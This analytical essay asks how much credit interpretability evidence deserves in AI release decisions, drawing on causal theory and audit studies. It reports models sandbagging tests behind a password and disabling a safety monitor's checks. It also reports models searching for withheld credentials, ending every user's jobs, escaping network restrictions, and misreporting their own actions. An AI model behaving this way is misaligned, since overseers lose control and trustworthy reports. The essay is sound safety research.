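Lawyers met the same problem in cases with several wrongdoers. Richard Wright, a scholar of tort law, proposed in 1985 that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set, which gives the NESS test its name. According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, he was building on the philosopher J. L. Mackie and on H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who had developed a largely identical test. Under the NESS test, a finding is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough for the decision and would not have been enough without the finding. The internal alarm and the company's rule form such a set, since the rule alone doesn't stop a release. The behavioral alarm and the rule form another, so both alarms are causes.

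Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, called Wright's work the most successful and influential in its area in recent years. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept the NESS test and that courts increasingly do once they learn of it, though he is assessing his own work. The test is also close to the structural-equation approach. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, gave conditions under which a NESS-based definition of causation agrees with his and Pearl's, and all the examples he and Pearl had considered meet those conditions.

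In cases of preemption, the result of the test depends on what "sufficient" means. Thursday's finding and the company's rule together guaranteed that the company would hold the model back, so on a loose reading the finding passes the test. To exclude it, we have to say that a sufficient set must include everything the process needed, including a release that was still on schedule on Thursday. The release was no longer on schedule by then, so the finding fails this stricter test. *Causation and the Law* identifies ambiguities in Wright's use of both "necessary" and "sufficient".

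All these theories give a verdict without saying how much a finding contributed. Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1/(*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the cause. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of her voters has a degree of 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. If she wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one of the remaining six could reverse the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. A finding that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

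When two alarms are each sufficient for the decision, the decision would depend on the internal alarm only if the behavioral results came out clean. That is one change, so the internal alarm's degree of responsibility is 1/2. With four such alarms, it would be 1/4.

The table gives the verdict on the internal alarm under each account.

| Account | Either alarm was enough; both arrived together | Behavioral alarm settled it first | Internal alarm settled it; behavioral testers would have found the flaw later | Both alarms were needed |
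|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict dependence | No influence | No influence | Influenced the date only | Influenced the decision |
| Halpern and Pearl | Cause | Not a cause | Cause | Cause |
| Halpern, 2015 | Part of a cause | Not a cause | Cause | Cause |
| NESS, strict reading of "sufficient" | Cause | Not a cause | Cause | Cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The degree is based on how many changes it would take for the outcome to depend on an alarm, regardless of how likely those changes were. A degree of 1/2 is therefore not a probability. The internal alarm gets 1/2 whether the behavioral flaw appeared in every test run or in a single run that the testers nearly skipped. Nor does 1/2 mean half the credit, because the degrees don't have to add up to 1. When the company needs both alarms, each has a degree of 1.

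Chockler and Halpern account for uncertainty with a separate measure, the "degree of blame", which is the average degree of responsibility across the situations that someone considers possible, weighted by probability. Suppose an analyst of a past decision thinks there is a 50% chance that either alarm alone was enough, a 30% chance that the behavioral alarm settled the decision first, and a 20% chance that the company needed both. The internal alarm's degree of blame is then 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.45. But there is only a 20% chance that the company would have released the model without the internal alarm, and this is the relevant figure for whether the decision would have been different.

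Researchers disagree about which theory of actual causation is right. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, distinguishes twelve formal definitions before recommending one, and Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one. For release decisions, the choice of definition matters less than the facts about timing and sufficiency needed to apply any of them.

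### Whether a redundant alarm deserves credit

An executive deciding whether to keep an interpretability team might not be persuaded by these theories. She could accept that the team's alarm was a cause of last month's delay under Halpern and Pearl's definition, and that it was a necessary element of a sufficient set. But without the team, she would still have held back the same model on the same day. If she is assigning credit to work out what she got for her money, these theories would have her credit an alarm that made no practical difference.

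Legal theorists face a similar complaint, because a defendant can contribute to an injury that the victim would have suffered anyway. Wright separates the question of what caused an injury from the questions of who is legally responsible and who finally has to pay. He also distinguishes contribution from a limit on liability in the title of *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability*. The executive can likewise accept that the alarm contributed to the delay and still deny that this alone justifies the team's budget.

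The usual reply is that strict dependence is an even worse guide to budgets. The more good tests a company has, the more often several of them will catch the same flaw, and the less often its decision to hold a model back will depend on any one of them. With enough good tests, no team would get credit for stopping anything. If the executive cut every team whose alarm made no difference last month, she would cut both, and the next flawed model would go out. Chockler and Halpern point out that engineers who want a fault-tolerant system should make sure that no component has a high degree of responsibility, so a low degree can be a sign of good design.

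This reply defends having more than one test. It doesn't show that the second test should be an internals-based one, or that it is worth its cost. For that, the executive has to consider many flawed models instead of one. Suppose the behavioral tests catch 80% of flaws, the internals-based test catches 70%, and whether one catches a flaw has no bearing on whether the other does. Then out of 100 flawed models:

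| | Internals-based test catches the flaw | Internals-based test misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Behavioral tests catch the flaw** | 56 | 24 |
| **Behavioral tests miss it** | 14 | 6 |

The internals-based test reduces the number of flawed releases from 20 to 6. The whole reduction comes from the 14 models that only this test catches, which the company would otherwise have released. In the 56 cases where behavioral testing also raises an alarm, the internals-based test doesn't change whether the company releases the model, however much responsibility for the decision we assign to it.

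This seems to me the wrong place to use the causal theories for budgeting, but it does not make them useless.

 They describe how one past decision came about, while a budget depends on how often the test will catch what the others miss.

The figure of 14 assumes that the two kinds of test miss flaws independently of each other. If the internals-based test catches only flaws that the behavioral tests also catch, it prevents no additional flawed releases. If it is especially good at catching the flaws that evaluation-aware models conceal, it could prevent up to 20. Only experiments that measure the overlap can determine where a real test falls between these limits.

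### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic said it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 "largely" because of the model's cyber capabilities. In testing, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic feared that broad access would speed up attacks.

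That evidence was behavioral. Although a model can hide an ability during a test, producing a working exploit demonstrates that it has the ability. Once testers have seen the exploits, an internals-based method can confirm little more.

Anthropic did study the model's internals, and the system card has sections on monitoring its activations during training, the representations behind destructive actions, cases where it covered up wrongdoing, and its unstated awareness of being evaluated. These analyses mostly concern what the model tends to do, whereas the reason for the restriction was what other people could do with it. That reason would have remained even if the analyses had found no problems, because a model with no hidden aims can still help an attacker who misleads it.

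An alarming result could have been a second sufficient reason for the restriction, making it overdetermined, but that doesn't appear to have happened. Anthropic judged the overall misalignment risk to be very low, though higher than for earlier models, and described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model by essentially all available measures. It also warned that the model's rare misaligned actions could be very concerning because the model was so capable. Those actions may be part of what the word "largely" leaves out, but Anthropic cited no internals-based finding as a reason for the restriction when it explained its release decision. By Anthropic's account, then, such findings get no credit for the restriction under any theory in the table.

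The restriction did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, so readers cannot find the rule behind it in the policy's text. The company's formal assessment was that catastrophic risks remained low. Even if internals-based evidence had been essential to that assessment, the restriction had a different basis.

Other parts of the decision could have depended on evidence from the model's internals. Anthropic gave the model to organizations that maintain important software, where an agent that concealed its actions could do serious damage. Clear internal evidence that the model intended to sabotage their work might have led Anthropic to refuse them access too. Internal evidence could also have mattered wherever a low test score was reassuring. For example, Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel chemical and biological weapons.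 Signs in the model's activations that it was deliberately underperforming would have undermined that conclusion and the stated level of risk that relied on it. Anthropic reported neither kind of evidence, so these examples show where internal evidence could have influenced the decision, but not whether it did.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026 and build into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope and for telling users what work it had done.

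According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, in tests the model sometimes continued with a project without asking permission and relied on external tools when that was unsafe. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that internal evaluations found more deceptive behavior than in the previous model, including failures to disclose its actions accurately. Testers can detect all of this without looking inside the model, by comparing a log of its actions with its instructions and with what it told the user.

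None of these reports mentions internals-based evidence, and neither does Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. This is weak evidence that OpenAI had none, because all four draw on the same Wall Street Journal story and Jain's published remarks are too brief to cover every test. OpenAI may also have had a probe that detected deception. If the probe's result and the behavioral results were each enough to stop the release, the decision was overdetermined. The probe was preempted if the behavioral results settled the matter first. The published reports are consistent with both possibilities, and with the simpler one that nobody looked at the model's internals.

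A reassuring internal finding probably wouldn't have saved the release. Suppose researchers had shown that the model gave false reports because it lost track of its own actions, and that it had no internal representation of deceiving anyone. Users would still have received false reports, and the standard Jain described concerns what the model does and what it tells users. Such a finding could matter more afterward, since Digital Trends reports that OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the regression.

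A separate incident might have made OpenAI miss the October date even with perfect alignment results. After an agent in training got around its network restrictions on September 20, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Mint notes that the incident involved a different model, and it's unclear from the reports whether the pause covered GPT-6.1 Astra. Even if it did, the failed tests would still explain why OpenAI shelved the model instead of postponing it.

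## Experiments that grant or withhold access to model internals

In the invented example of 100 flawed models, an internals-based test caught 14 flaws that behavioral tests missed. Researchers can measure the real overlap between the two kinds of tests if they know what the flaws are. They train a flaw into a model, give internals-based tools to only some of the auditors, and compare how often auditors with and without them find the flaw.

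Suppose 8 of 16 auditors find a flaw with a certain tool, and only 1 of 16 finds it without. If the groups are otherwise alike, at most one of the eight successful auditors would have found the flaw anyway, so at least seven needed the tool. In general, if a share *p*₁ of auditors succeeds with the tool and a share *p*₀ succeeds without it, then

(*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁ ≤ share of successes that needed the tool ≤ (1 − *p*₀)/*p*₁

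A lower limit below 0 counts as 0, and an upper limit above 1 counts as 1. The upper limit holds because an auditor can need the tool only if she would have failed without it. With so few auditors, chance can change both limits considerably.

### Access to weights and access to training data

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game, in which human teams searched a model for a flaw without knowing what it was. The model had a hidden objective of reward hacking, or exploiting faults in the system that scores it, and the researchers had also trained it to conceal that objective. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams detected the objective.

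The number of winning teams doesn't by itself show how much access to the weights helped. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) distinguishes three ways to audit a model: searching its training data, questioning it, and examining its weights or activations. Suppose a team with both the weights and the training data wins, and a team with neither loses. The winners may have succeeded by searching the training documents for suspicious phrases, without using the weights. To separate the effects of the weights and the data, an experimenter would need four groups: one with only the weights, one with only the data, one with both and one with neither.

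Some later experimenters avoided the problem by giving no auditor the training data. That isolates the effect of access to the model's internals, but it doesn't match the situation of a developer, who has the data. A developer doesn't need the internals to find a flaw that a search of the data would expose, even if an outside auditor without the data does.

### Flaws that behavioral auditors find anyway

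Anthropic tested how well its behavioral auditing works when a model makes no effort to hide its sabotage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. When asked to fix a crashing safety monitor, one of them switched off the monitor's checks for misaligned behavior. Two other versions were harmless. An automated agent ran the models through about 700 scenarios and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

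The auditor judged all five models correctly and put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs. The study describes no group with internals-based tools, and such a group could not have done better. It would be false to claim that nobody would have found a flaw this overt without interpretability, although the evidence is one auditor's success on five models.

The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The transcripts that incriminated the other two were hard to find among thousands that showed milder misbehavior. Compared with the agent's summaries alone, an internals-based tool might have looked essential, even though the auditors only had to read the highest-scoring transcripts.

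People can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, so Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents on Marks's model. AuditBench, by Sheshadri and colleagues, extended such comparisons to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained to be less likely to disclose it. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited every version 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could write up to 25,000 tokens (word fragments) per audit before making ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

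The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. It did best with black-box tools, which need no access to the target model's internals, when a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for it. Success rose to 58.0% when the tool had the target continue raw text, 53.2% when the target wrote the user's next message, and 51.6% when the tool supplied the opening words of the target's answer. None of the five internals-based tools did as well overall. Steering the target toward honesty cut success to 22.3%, partly because steered models often claimed to have faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

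The five internals-based tools did help with some targets. On average, they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered success by three to four percentage points.

One of the hidden behaviors was skepticism toward specific laws regulating AI. On one version of this model, the agent found the behavior in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's features for AI governance and criticism of government gave the agent topics to ask about. By the formula, at least seven of the eight successes with the autoencoder needed it. But the agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 audits with either of two black-box tools. If those tools are the baseline instead of chat alone, at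 most one of the eight successes needed the autoencoder. So the claim that the finding "would have been missed" is true for an auditor who only chats with the model, but mostly false if the auditor has good prompting tools.

For some flaws, the internals-based tools did not help. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely noticed this by chatting with the model, and none of the internals-based tools changed that. When the agent instead had the model write users' messages, the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to the flaw in 15 of 16 audits on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

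### Flaws that behavioral auditors miss

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a game in which behavioral auditing did miss a model's flaw. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models that sandbag, meaning they hide an ability during tests. A red team built five models, two of which sandbagged. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on many tests unless its prompt contained a password, and Oak underperformed only on a hacking test. The other three were harmless, though the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion.

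Three or four auditors then had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use deception probes. In a second phase, they had 80 more hours and could also fine-tune the models. The table gives the auditors' stated probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Actual type | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on the hacking test | 93% | 49% |
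| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. They found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts, and prompting raised its scores less than it did those of some harmless models. Fine-tuning on one correct solution to a test problem exposed Cedar, because its scores then jumped, even on other tests.

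Without access to the weights, then, these auditors would probably have missed Cedar, but that doesn't mean they needed interpretability. The result counts as internals-based evidence because fine-tuning changes a model's weights. However, the auditors only compared test scores before and after fine-tuning, and didn't have to explain the model's computations. A developer with no interpretability team could do the same. Probes would matter more to an outside auditor who is allowed to read a model's activations but not to retrain it, because the deception probe had also pointed to Cedar in phase one.

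The game had only one team of auditors, who worked on the same models in both phases, so extra time may explain some of the improvement. The auditors also ran out of time before they could fine-tune Oak on the hacking test, and they dropped their correct suspicion of it. Taylor and colleagues later found that this fine-tuning would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

Cedar's answers revealed nothing, but many models will explain their behavior if asked. With those models, an internals-based tool may seem to help only because nobody asked. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the "elicitation confounder" in *Pando*. To control for it, they trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. A third of the models were trained to state their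 real reasons, a third to state false ones, and a third were not trained to give reasons.

An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. The table shows the percentage it predicted correctly, depending on what else it received. The margins of error are about plus or minus two percentage points.

| Extra information | Model states real reasons | Model has no training in giving reasons | Model states false reasons |
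|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |

Gradients measure how much a small change in each part of the input would shift the model's answer. Relevance patching is a related way to score each part's contribution, and both methods require the weights. Compared with asking the model, they helped most when it gave false reasons. When it gave real ones, asking did at least as well as any internals-based tool. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit in any of the three groups. Zhong and colleagues traced the difference to what each method measures. Gradient scores depended heavily on whether a fact was part of the rule, while scores from the other tools mostly reflected which fact it was, or nothing relevant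 to the rule.

They also prove a limit on what any such tool can add. Let *D* be the decisions the auditor has seen, *V* the model's stated reasons, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new case and *Y* the model's decision on it. For an auditor who makes the best possible use of all this,

0 ≤ accuracy with *W* − accuracy without *W* ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

The conditional mutual information, *I*, measures how much the tool reveals about the decision to someone who already knows everything else. If the tool only repeats information already in the model's responses, *I* is zero. Zero is the lower limit on the tool's benefit only for ideal auditors. The agents in AuditBench sometimes did worse with an extra tool because it distracted them.

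Even on models that gave false reasons, relevance patching's advantage depends on the behavioral method it is compared with. A simple program that looked only at the ten decisions, but correctly assumed that the rules were decision trees, scored 78.5% on those models, about the same as relevance patching. The advantage also shrinks as more decisions are observed. With three decisions instead of ten, relevance patching led the agent without extra information by about ten points when the model gave false reasons or had not been trained to give them. A developer can observe far more than ten decisions, which favors behavioral testing, but seldom knows what kind of rule to look for.

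### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

All these experiments rely on planted flaws, which can be easier to see in the activations than natural ones. Training a model on one narrow behavior tends to leave traces of that behavior even when the conversation is about something else, while a natural flaw may leave no such traces. For example, if a model has been trained to keep a secret word, an auditor can look for concepts that are active as its reply begins but appear nowhere in the prompt.

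*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested internals-based tools on natural behaviors. In one example, a model misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", so the names had misled it. The researchers collected many such cases by having an AI investigator edit prompts and measure the effects, at about $1 to $2 per investigation. A second AI agent then read the original conversation and predicted whether a given edit would change the behavior, either with no tool, with a sparse autoencoder or with one of two activation verbalizers.

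None of the tools improved the agent's predictions. This held for agents built on models from three companies, and it still held after another AI model spent a night trying to find better prompts and settings for the tools. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never said that one caused the other. For one of the verbalizers, an explicit causal statement appeared in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behavior.

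Karvonen and colleagues also reexamined four published cases in which a verbalizer had suggested why a model behaved strangely. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because some of its training prompts had been translated into English while the responses stayed in the original language. Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behavior alone. It is less clear whether investigators would have thought of these causes without the verbalizer, because someone would still have had to pick the right guess from a list of plausible causes and check it.

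The test behind this negative result covered only behaviors whose causes the researchers could demonstrate by editing prompts, because they needed to know the right answers. It therefore could not include a flaw that only internals-based methods would reveal. It also excluded steering, because an agent that could intervene on the model would have been running the experiment instead of predicting its result. The findings therefore bear only indirectly on unstated evaluation awareness, which no simple prompt edit can confirm or rule out. Karvonen and colleagues still consider them a bad sign for such cases. That seems fair, since a tool's failure to identify causes that can be checked is a reason to trust it less where the answer can't be checked.

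Planting a flaw can help black-box auditors too. AuditBench's most successful tool, text continuation, found 86.6% of the behaviors in models that had learned them from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. Such models can reproduce the kind of text they learned from, so prompting alone gives the auditor a glimpse of the training data. A flaw that arose by accident may have no document describing it. By contrast, Cedar's makers trained it to defeat behavioral tests, which probably made it harder to catch than a model that had picked up sandbagging by accident and had to reason about when to do it.

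The way researchers plant a flaw also affects the comparison. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that many models in the Pando study had lost some of their general conversational ability. They retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method. The logit lens, which translates activations into the words they make likely, was more helpful to an agent trying to recover a model's rule when the model had regained more of its general abilities. Damage to the models may therefore explain some of the tool's poor results, although the evidence is only a correlation.

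Wang and colleagues then planted three kinds of medical bias, such as recommending low doses for Asian patients, and had an AI agent audit 163 models three times with each set of tools. The agent had 15 turns per audit, and each call to an internals-based tool used two. All three of these tools helped with the racial bias. For the bias toward aggressive treatment of young patients, steering lowered the agent's average score by 0.21 on a five-point scale. The agent did best without the tools when the models mentioned the bias in their written reasoning, as one would expect from Pando.

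The tools are also changing. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, improved one of the verbalizers that had failed to help Karvonen's agents, partly by letting it use several layers at once and reducing its false claims. They also found that training the verbalizer for longer could make it worse at some auditing tasks. Both failed and successful comparisons are therefore evidence about a particular version of a tool.

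### From a detected flaw to a release decision

In the sandbagging game, a correct finding from model internals did not change the auditors' recommendation. The deception probe gave Cedar strongly elevated scores on many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. The auditors nevertheless wrote that they were confident "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Without the probe, they would presumably have recommended the same thing.

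The auditors had reasons to distrust the probe. It also responded to the double negatives that the red team had added, and a poorly chosen baseline made harmless Maple look suspicious. On Oak, the auditors' own checks showed that the probe didn't work, and they were right to ignore it. On Cedar, the probe gave them the signal they needed, but they couldn't distinguish it from the false alarms. Taylor and colleagues say that a closer look at which words set off the Cedar probe could have made the auditors more confident, but not certain.

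The AI agents in AuditBench also failed to use good evidence. In a model that cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers, a sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the format of such problems. The agents responded with generic questions about puzzles and code and didn't test for cheating. A tool's accuracy when tested alone is therefore a poor guide to what an auditor will conclude from using it.

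AuditBench's scoring is also too lenient for a company's needs. An agent that makes nine false accusations and one true one gets full credit. All 56 models have a planted flaw, so the success rates include no penalty for accusing a harmless model. An executive who knows that at least nine of ten accusations are wrong has little reason to delay a release. The saboteur study is more realistic in this respect because it included harmless models, and its auditor said he "would try hard to block broad deployment" of the saboteurs. But that is one auditor's stated intention in a game, and other people would make the final decision in a real release.

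Some of the planted flaws might not delay a release even if everyone believed the finding. A company that learned its model was too flattering might release it anyway and adjust it later. Internals-based tools raised detection by 6.7 percentage points on some AuditBench models. If half of those extra findings were convincing and serious enough to stop a release, the tools would change the decision for about 3 in 100 flawed models, and for fewer if the company already used the better black-box tools.

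A finding can also influence a decision without appearing among the reasons for it. When the sparse autoencoder suggested that a model had views on AI regulation, the agent questioned the model until the bias showed in its answers. A company in the same position could present those answers to its executives as purely behavioral evidence, without mentioning the autoencoder.

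## When many evidence streams are pooled into one decision

In February 2026, Anthropic combined behavioral and internals-based tests in a single review to decide whether its staff could use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as an agent. Previously, it had let staff use a new version once the tests from training looked good enough. This model was so much more capable that Anthropic worried it might act against the company from inside the company's systems. So for 24 hours, Anthropic kept the model out of tools such as Claude Code, which let a model edit files and run commands.

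During that time, a team from Anthropic's alignment, interpretability and security groups ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. In one, an AI investigator put the model through many invented scenarios and looked for misbehavior. In another, the team repeated this audit while steering the model to suppress its awareness of being tested. Others checked whether the model was sandbagging and how much it could reason without writing anything down. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights. The team also replayed a week of real requests that staff had made to coding agents.

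The team then compiled its findings into one recommendation to go ahead. It had found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, meaning harmful aims that a model pursues across many situations. But it had also found that the model was better than its predecessor at completing secret side tasks without a monitor noticing, and that the model sometimes made up steps of its work. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation and lifted the block.

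The most concerning behaviors emerged only after the review, when staff were using the model under monitoring. Early versions searched for login credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. When a researcher asked one version to end a single evaluation job, it ended all similar jobs for every user. Anthropic admits that the review missed the worst of this because the AI investigator struggles to fake very long sessions, the worst behaviors are rare, a small group of testers can't reproduce the variety of real work, and the 24-hour limit encouraged the team to look for blatant failures. Anthropic still thinks the review was worth doing and plans to repeat it for future models.

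### What the steered audit added

The team would probably have made the same recommendation without the steered audit. The system card gives no separate result for that audit, but it describes a similar experiment on an early version of the model. Researchers suppressed the model's representations of being tested, of being monitored, and of behaving differently when observed. For comparison, they also suppressed irrelevant representations, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it.

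Suppressing the test-related representations made the model somewhat more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from an operator. It had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without it. If the steered results in the February review were similar, they were consistent with the unsteered audit, and the team had plenty of other reasons to go ahead.

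If the model had started planning sabotage once it no longer suspected a test, the team would have had the kind of evidence it was looking for and might well have recommended waiting. So the opposite result from the steered audit could have changed the decision, even though omitting the audit probably would not have.

The steered audit was also unlikely to catch what the review missed. The trouble arose in long sessions on networked computers, which the audit reproduced poorly, and steering can't add anything to a scenario.

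A steered audit is harder to classify. It counts as internals-based evidence because it requires steering, but testers record the model's behavior. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of scenarios normally and in 1.5% when steered. An ordinary audit would have found the 1% rate without access to the model's internals. Steering adds the comparison, which is some evidence that the low rate doesn't depend on the model recognizing the test. Interpretability therefore deserves credit for part of the audit.

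There are other ways to get that reassurance. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), released with the Mythos Preview system card, calls monitored use by the company's own staff its "primary mitigation" for evaluation awareness. If a model misbehaves less during real work, that can't be because it has spotted a fake scenario. Steering provides "some evidence" about more extreme or adversarial situations, which rarely arise in ordinary work. Anthropic concedes that it has no direct evidence that steering would reliably expose a model that misbehaves only when it thinks a situation is real. It also didn't use steering in its most realistic audits.

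By April, losing the steering results would have weakened Anthropic's case mainly where it concerned unusual situations. In February, staff had not yet used the model widely, so the team had to rely more on steering and replayed requests. A method can therefore matter more to one decision than to another about the same model.

### A threshold on the total

Anthropic describes no formula for combining the tracks, and executives seldom use one. A simple formula is still useful for seeing how a stream of evidence can contribute to a decision that doesn't depend on it. Suppose a company gives each stream points for how strongly it favors a delay, and delays the release if

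*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ + *w*₄ ≥ 20

The invented points below add up to 31, so the company delays.

| Evidence stream | Points | Total without it | Decision without it | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral evaluations | 12 | 19 | Release | 14/24 |
| Model internals | 8 | 23 | Delay | 6/24 |
| Monitoring | 6 | 25 | Delay | 2/24 |
| External testing | 5 | 26 | Delay | 2/24 |

The middle columns show a leave-one-out analysis, which removes each stream in turn and leaves the others unchanged. Only the behavioral evidence was essential to the decision to delay. Without the internals-based evidence, the company would still have had 23 points and delayed.

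The last column gives a different answer, using an index that Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik devised in 1954 to measure the power of voters in a committee. To apply it to evidence, suppose the streams arrive one at a time, in each of the 24 possible orders, and the credit goes to the stream that brings the total to at least 20. If external testing comes first, then behavioral evidence, then internals, the total goes from 5 to 17 to 25, so the internals-based evidence gets the credit. It gets the credit in six orders, those where it arrives after the behavioral evidence and before at least one other stream. Monitoring gets the credit only when it arrives third, after behavioral evidence and external testing.

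The shares don't follow the points closely. Internals have only two more points than monitoring but three times the share, because behavioral evidence and internals are the only pair of streams that can reach 20 points without a third.

Leave-one-out is the right measure for asking whether this delay would have happened anyway. The index is for dividing the credit for a result that several streams produced together. Its shares always add up to 1, unlike degrees of responsibility, but neither shares nor degrees of responsibility are probabilities. If the points and the threshold are right, the probability that the company would have released the model if it had lacked the internals-based evidence is zero.

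Nobody knows the executives' threshold that precisely. If it had been 24 instead of 20, the company would still have delayed with all its evidence, but would not have delayed without the internals-based evidence. An analyst who can't tell whether the threshold was 20 or 24 can't say whether the delay depended on that evidence.

The answer also changes if a finding is reversed rather than removed. Suppose reassuring findings subtract as many points as alarming ones add. If the internals-based finding had been worth −8 instead of 8, the total would have been 15, and the company would have released the model. A reassuring result from monitoring would have brought the total to 19, also low enough for a release. A reassuring result from external testing would have brought it only to 21, and the company would still have delayed.

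Steered tests make the tally even harder. Suppose 4 of the 12 behavioral points came from rerunning tests with steering. The company could count those points as behavioral or as internals-based, or recognize that they required both.

| How the company counts the steered tests | Without behavioral evidence | Without internals | Behavioral index | Internals index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As behavioral | 19, release | 23, delay | 14/24 | 6/24 |
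| As internals-based | 23, delay | 19, release | 6/24 | 14/24 |
| As requiring both | 19, release | 19, release | 12/24 | 12/24 |

The evidence is the same in every row, but whether the internals-based evidence is dispensable or essential depends on how the steered tests are counted. Counting them as requiring both kinds of evidence is the most accurate, because a company needs behavioral tests to rerun and access to activations to steer. On that count, the delay depended on both. A company that files steered audits under only "behavioral testing" or only "interpretability" will therefore understate what the other contributed.

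### Overlapping evidence and order of arrival

Adding up points from different evidence streams makes sense only if each stream provides new information. The addition is statistically justified when the points are logarithms of likelihood ratios (how many times more likely a finding is for a flawed model than for a safe one) and the streams' errors are independent. In real reviews, streams often overlap. The interpretability team may study the same transcripts that alarmed the behavioral testers, and then both teams report the same problem.

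Suppose some of the 8 internals-based points repeat information already in the behavioral evidence. The correct total counts that information once. Removing either stream leaves the shared information in the total, because the other stream still supplies it.

| Points that overlap | Correct total | Streams whose removal would reverse the delay | Index, in 24ths (behavioral, internals, monitoring, external) |
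|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | Behavioral | 14, 6, 2, 2 |
| 5 | 26 | Behavioral | 12, 4, 4, 4 |
| 8 | 23 | Behavioral, monitoring, external | 8, 0, 8, 8 |

When the overlap is complete, the internals-based evidence adds nothing, and monitoring and external testing become essential. Executives who simply added up the points would think they were 11 above the threshold when they were only 3 above it. They would also wrongly conclude that they could have skipped external testing, without which the correct total would have been 18, below the threshold.

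Evidence streams can also share a weakness without reporting the same facts. In-house audits and external tests may both find no problems because the model recognizes both as tests. A leave-one-out analysis removes one but still counts the other, so it can miss the shared weakness. A better check is to remove all the streams that rely on the same assumption together. In the original tally, removing both behavioral evaluations and external testing leaves only 14 points.

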